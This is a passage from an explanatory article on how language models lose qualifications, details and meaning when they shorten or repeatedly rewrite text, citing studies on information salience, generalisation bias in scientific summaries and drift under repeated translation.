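The Twitter experiment is also a poor guide to many rounds of cutting, because each person cut the original tweet only once. Three successive cuts of 15 per cent would take a 250-character tweet to about 154 characters, slightly shorter than the 165 at which shortened versions still did better than the baseline. A loop with a shrinking length limit can therefore shorten the text too much even if the cut in each round looks moderate.

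Unlike a human reader, a language model does roughly the same amount of computation for each token it reads, whether the token is "the" or a new name, so a denser prompt of the same length doesn't take noticeably longer to process. It may still lead to worse answers. Brach and colleagues got worse answers from two small models they tested on Chain of Density summaries, although missing content could also explain their results.

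Like knowledgeable readers, a model can also use what it learned in training to fill in some missing links. It may work out why closing a street increases traffic nearby. But it can't recover the reason for a user's private instruction if the reviser has cut that reason from the only copy.

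## Comparisons of shortened texts with their sources: lost qualifications and details

When the original text still exists, researchers can compare a shortened version with it and list what was lost. Missing names and numbers are easy to find this way, but lost nuance is harder because a shortened text can keep every name and number and still make a much stronger claim than its source.

### Six kinds of qualification

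Nuance here means the qualifications that limit a claim: hedges such as "may", limits of scope such as "in mice", conditions, exceptions, attribution (who makes the claim) and disagreement (who disputes it). A reader can check whether the shortened text keeps each qualification from the source and attaches it to the same claim.

This invented finding has 40 words and one qualification of each kind:

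> According to its manufacturer, a new drug may slow memory loss in mice by 30 per cent when treatment begins early, except in diabetic animals. A second laboratory later repeated the experiment with more mice and found no effect.

With a limit of 25 words, a reviser might write:

> A new drug may slow memory loss in mice by 30 per cent when treatment begins early, but a second laboratory later found no effect.

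With a limit of 15, the text might become:

> A new drug slows memory loss by 30 per cent if patients start treatment early.

| | 40 words | 25 words | 15 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution to the manufacturer | Yes | No | No |
| Exception for diabetic animals | Yes | No | No |
| Larger number of mice in the second experiment | Yes | No | No |
| Hedge: "may" | Yes | Yes | No |
| Scope: "in mice" | Yes | Yes | Now "patients" |
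| Disagreement: no effect in a second laboratory | Yes | Yes | No |
| Condition: early treatment | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Size of the effect: 30 per cent | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The 25-word version omits who reported the result, so readers will probably trust the result more than they otherwise would, but it doesn't contradict the original. The 15-word version is false because the researchers tested mice, not patients, and the conflicting results don't establish that the drug works at all.

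This error was avoidable within the limit. "A new drug may slow memory loss in mice, but another laboratory found no effect" also has 15 words, and it is true. It omits the 30 per cent figure and the timing of the treatment, so a reviser that counts names and numbers would choose the false version.

A person can reduce this risk by listing the important qualifications before the cutting starts, so that a program can reject any version that lacks them. The list should pair each qualification with its claim, because single words, such as the content anchors in the exact-length experiments, can remain in a sentence that means something else. All six qualifications in the example fit into 22 words: "Early treatment with a new drug may slow memory loss in non-diabetic mice, its manufacturer says, but another laboratory found no effect." A 25-word limit therefore leaves room for all six, but with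 a 15-word limit someone must decide which matter most.

### Which content models cut first

The reviser in this example valued a figure more than the words that qualified it. To find out what real models value, Trienes, Schlötterer and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models*, had 13 models summarise the same documents at several lengths. They assumed that a model short of space drops the content it treats as least important. The method had four steps:

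1. Each model summarised a document in up to 10, 20, 50, 100 and 200 words.
2. GPT-4o read samples of the summaries and wrote questions that most documents of that type should answer, such as which treatment a medical trial tested. The researchers merged similar questions, which left 10 to 21 for each type of document.
3. Llama 3.1 8B answered each question from the full document and split the answer into single claims.
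4. A checking program determined which of these claims each summary supported.

If a 50-word summary supports three of the four claims in an answer, the question is 75 per cent answerable at that length. The documents were 200 abstracts of randomised medical trials, 90 meeting transcripts, and sections of research papers on astrophysics and language processing. The limits were stated in the prompts and no program enforced them, but the summaries were generally shorter than the limit.

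Even 10-word summaries of the medical trials usually covered the subject of the study and the condition it treated. The study design and the statistical significance of the results appeared mostly in summaries of 100 words or more. Only about a quarter of the abstracts reported adverse effects, but summaries of those abstracts mentioned them fairly consistently, so models did not simply drop whatever was rare in this kind of text.

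The models also chose similar claims each time they summarised the same trial abstract. Across five summaries by one model, agreement was about 0.80, where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. A length limit therefore makes models select content in a stable order of priority, which is necessary for choosing well between what to keep and what to cut.

That order didn't match what experts considered important. Trienes and colleagues asked 18 people with relevant expertise, including physicians for the medical trials, to rate the importance of each question from 1 to 5. The average correlation between these ratings and the content of the models' summaries was 0.24, where 1 would mean the same order of importance and 0 no relation. Summaries made of randomly chosen text scored 0.22.

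Part of the mismatch comes from disagreement among the experts, whose ratings for astrophysics papers correlated with each other at only 0.16. But the experts agreed moderately well on medical trials, at 0.46. The models averaged 0.25 on those trials, and random text scored 0.31. This difference means little with only 21 questions, but there is no sign that the models chose better than chance. The models did better on meetings, where four of them scored between 0.51 and 0.59 and random text scored 0.16.

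The study gives examples of the mismatch, with all scores on a scale from 1 to 5:

| Content | Priority in the model's summaries | Model's own rating | Experts' rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main outcome of a trial | 4.6 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Comparison of treated and control groups | 3.2 | 4.6 | 5.0 |
| Significant statistical results of a trial | 2.5 | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| Implications or recommendations of a trial | 4.6 | 3.6 | 2.0 |
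| Limitations of an astrophysics study | 1.1 | 3.6 | 2.3 |

The summaries gave more space to recommendations than the physicians wanted, and less to the comparison behind them. One physician wrote that readers should work out the implications for themselves. The experts didn't rate limitations highly either, and one would leave them to readers who examine the whole study. Leaving them out is reasonable when readers can easily open the paper, but in a revision loop the latest version may be the only one anybody reads.

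The models' own ratings matched the experts' more closely than their summaries did. GPT-4o's ratings correlated with the experts' at 0.53, and the content of its summaries at 0.25. A reviser might therefore make better cuts if it first listed what had to stay. Liu, Ding and Henao (2026) tried a similar prompt in *Learning to Control Summaries with Score Ranking*, telling a model to write down the key facts and then summarise them. The resulting summaries scored well below those of a Llama model that the researchers had trained to write good summaries. This comparison doesn't show whether the list helped, because the training could explain the difference.

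In the experiment by Trienes and colleagues, the models worked from the full document and never revised a summary. The results show what a model tends to leave out when space is short, a choice a reviser has to make in every round. They don't show whether a model would recognise that a critic's new point matters more than an old one. Trienes and colleagues also note that other prompting methods, such as Chain of Density, might change what the models prioritise.

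### Claims that become broader

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, studied lost qualifications directly. They compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the scientific texts behind them, which were 200 abstracts and 100 full medical articles. They classified a conclusion as generalised if it did at least one of the following:

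- It made a claim about a whole category, such as "parental warmth is protective", without saying how many or which people it covered.
- It described the results in the present tense, as if they held beyond the people in the study.
- It recommended an action.

Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 already had a generalised conclusion. The table shows how many of the summaries had one, depending on whether the prompt simply asked for a summary or also told the model not to introduce inaccuracies:

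| Model | Plain request | Request for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 56 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |

Asking for accuracy made the problem worse for every model in the table except Claude. Across the study, the request multiplied the odds of a generalised conclusion by 1.90, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.11 to 3.26. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that mentioning inaccuracies might make them more likely, just as telling people not to think of something can bring it to mind, but they didn't test this. A third prompt, with an instruction to work step by step, made no significant difference overall.

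For the full articles, Peters and Chin-Yee also had summaries by medical experts from *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. These were not significantly more general than the articles. The odds of a generalised conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek as in the experts' summaries. Peters and Chin-Yee describe this as almost five times as likely, but an odds ratio exaggerates the difference in likelihood when the outcome is common. If 20 per cent of the experts' summaries had generalised conclusions, this ratio would mean that 55 per cent of the models' summaries did, which is less than three times the experts' share.

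The lost qualifications varied widely in importance. According to one abstract, a weekly dose of dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, without affecting their body mass index. Llama 3.3 turned this into the claim that dulaglutide is an effective and safe treatment option for this group. It dropped the dose, the period, the placebo and the lack of effect on body mass, and it added safety, which was not in the quoted conclusion. By contrast, a DeepSeek summary counted as broader because it changed "was associated" to "is associated" in a finding that linked weight-loss surgery with fewer cancers. It kept the patient group and the comparison with people who had no surgery.

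A length limit can't explain the change of tense, which saves no words. The models also broadened the claims under the plain prompt, which set no limit. Deleting "in mice" does save words, so a tight budget could easily make the problem worse, but removing the budget wouldn't solve it.

Two of the remedies that Peters and Chin-Yee recommend add no words to the text. A developer can instruct the model to report results in the past tense, and can set the temperature to 0, which reduces randomness. At temperature 0, the odds of a generalised conclusion were 76 per cent lower than at 0.7. They also recommend Claude, whose summaries did not differ significantly from the originals. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced 40 generalised conclusions from abstracts that contained 20, a difference that only narrowly missed significance.

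A program can also check each version against the source, but it has to do so in both directions. If it splits the new version into claims and looks for each one in the source, it will catch the "patients" in the 15-word drug summary but accept the 25-word version, because the source supports everything in it. To find the missing exception for diabetic animals, the program must split the source into claims and look for each one in the new version, as Trienes and colleagues did. Most of the claims it reports missing will be deliberate cuts, so it needs a list of the ones that matter.

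### Summaries of about 25 words

At very short lengths, a writer has to leave out almost everything. Lyu and Ke (2025), in *Not too long do read*, collected 35,626 short summaries that researchers had written in annotated bibliographies, mostly in biology and medicine. They gave five open models the abstracts of the same papers, five examples, and the word count of each human summary as a guide:

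| Text | Average words | Named entities per 100 words | US school grade needed to read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers' summaries | 25 | 5.6 | 15.3 |
| Gemma 3 | 29 | 4.5 | 19.2 |
| Llama 4 | 43 | 3.5 | 18.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 60 | 4.1 | 19.7 |
| gpt-oss | 62 | 6.3 | 23.8 |
| Qwen3 | 153 | 4.9 | 22.9 |
| Original abstracts | 192 | 5.1 | 16.2 |

Only Gemma stayed close to the requested length. The averages for Qwen3 and Llama 4 overstate how much they typically wrote, because both sometimes repeated themselves at enormous length. DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss still averaged more than twice as many words as the researchers. These were all open models with any separate reasoning mode switched off, so newer commercial models may do better.

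The researchers' summaries also scored as the easiest to read on formulas that penalise long words and sentences, although they had a higher entity density than those of every model except gpt-oss. The researchers' sentences averaged 22 words, compared with 38 for gpt-oss, and 46 per cent of their words did not appear in the abstract, compared with 33 to 40 per cent for the models. A dense summary can therefore be fairly readable if the writer rephrases the material instead of putting the source's technical terms into longer sentences. The comparison somewhat favours the researchers, who may have read the whole paper and could choose the one point that mattered for their bibliography.

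Lyu and Ke also estimated which part of the abstract each word in a summary came from. People and models both drew most heavily on the results and least on the objectives. Both often opened summaries with words that weren't in the abstract, such as "study" and "demonstrates". An opening like "this study demonstrates" uses 12 per cent of a 25-word budget, the same as "may" and "in mice" together. The analysis sorted sentences into background, objectives, methods, results and conclusions, so it can't show how many qualifications were kept.

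Liu and colleagues argue that completeness and conciseness conflict when the number of words is limited. They trained models to favour one or the other on request, and illustrate the result with two summaries of their own abstract, a complete one of 91 words and a concise one of 37. The concise summary omits that the experiments covered three models, which limits the scope of the findings. In this example, the complete summary is more complete mostly because it is longer.

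A test with human judges was meant to remove this advantage by using 60 pairs of summaries with equal numbers of sentences. When asked which summary was more complete, the judges agreed with the model's setting 85 per cent of the time on average. This suggests that the model can change how much it covers without adding sentences. But it could still have written longer sentences, as Llama did when it had a sentence limit, so the test doesn't show that the model used the same number of words better.

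A system can raise the word limit when the marked qualifications don't fit. In the drug example, letting a 15-word limit rise to 22 words would keep all six. The extra words should be available only for qualifications on the list, since otherwise any critic's request could justify raising the limit and accretion would return. None of these studies tested such a rule, so its benefit is plausible but unmeasured.

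### Meaning under repeated rewriting

A single summary can't show whether losses build up over many rounds. A model might drop the same few qualifications at once and then leave the text alone, or it might lose a few more each time. Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, tested this by having models translate short English texts into another language and back up to 100 times, with no length limit. One news sentence changed as follows when Llama 3.1 8B translated it through Thai:

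| Round | Words | What the sentence reports |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | A lorry driver got a fine after slabs fell off his vehicle and wrote off a car worth £50,000 |
| 2 | 29 | Much the same, but the car is worth "up to" £50,000 and only damaged |
| 10 | 25 | A bus got a fine of $50,000 after a rock fell from it |
| 100 | 25 | A small car got $50,000 in compensation after a rock hit it and caused an explosion |

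The final sentence has the same number of words as the original, although nothing in the experiment controlled the length. A program that checked only the word count would have accepted every version in the table except the second. The number 50,000 also remained through all 100 rounds, so a check that used it as a content anchor would have passed every time, even though its meaning changed from the value of a car to a fine and then to compensation.

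Translation through Thai is an extreme case, since it caused the most damage, while French caused the least. In the most complex chain, each round used both Llama and the older Mistral 7B to pass a text through four other languages. The original supported only 5.4 per cent of the statements in the text after ten rounds and 4 per cent after 100, so nearly all the loss happened in the first ten rounds. The measure also misses some losses, because it checks only the statements that remain. For example, dropping an exception doesn't lower the score unless it makes the remaining claim false.

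Mohamed and colleagues also had models rephrase 30 news articles in English, which is closer to ordinary revision. Although they instructed the models to preserve the full meaning, factual accuracy fell more steadily than in translation and hadn't clearly levelled off after 100 rounds. The length was again free to change, so this is evidence that rewriting can reduce accuracy even without a length budget.

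A lower temperature helped, as it did for Peters and Chin-Yee. At a temperature close to zero, translation through French caused a slight loss in the first two rounds and almost none afterwards. Stricter prompts also helped, including one that told the model not to add, omit or change any detail. Peters and Chin-Yee found that asking for accuracy did harm, but they studied summarising, which has to leave some details out, whereas translation can keep them all. A loop with a length limit also has to leave details out, so a developer would need to test such an instruction before relying on it.

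Repeated rewriting can also preserve the gist of a text while losing its details. *Systematic Evaluation of the Quality of Synthetic Clinical Notes Rephrased by LLMs* (2026) tested this by having a model rephrase medical notes five times, each time starting from its last version. Programs trained on the rephrased notes still predicted equally well whether a patient would return to hospital, but they became progressively worse at assigning diagnosis codes, which depend on finer details. The description of the test mentions no length limit.

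*Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, under repeated rephrasing with some randomness, some texts kept drifting while others entered short cycles. Wu and colleagues conclude from their polished abstracts that repeated refinement can make a text more concise without losing its technical meaning. Their model was far stronger than those in the translation experiment, and they did not fix the text's length.

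Published writing gives a rough indication of what happens to hedges. *SciZoom* (2026) counted ten hedging words, including "may", "suggest" and "likely", in machine learning abstracts from before and after language models came into wide use. The rate fell by 22.8 per cent, from 1.88 to 1.45 per 1,000 words. A change in the length of abstracts can't directly explain a lower rate, but a change in topics or writing habits could. A revision loop could use the same word list as a quick check. It would flag a version that changed "may slow" to "slows", but not one that dropped "in mice".

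A revision loop should compare each new version with the original source as well as with the previous version. A reviewer who sees only two consecutive versions might accept many small changes in a row because each one looks harmless, such as changing a car worth £50,000 to one worth "up to" £50,000.
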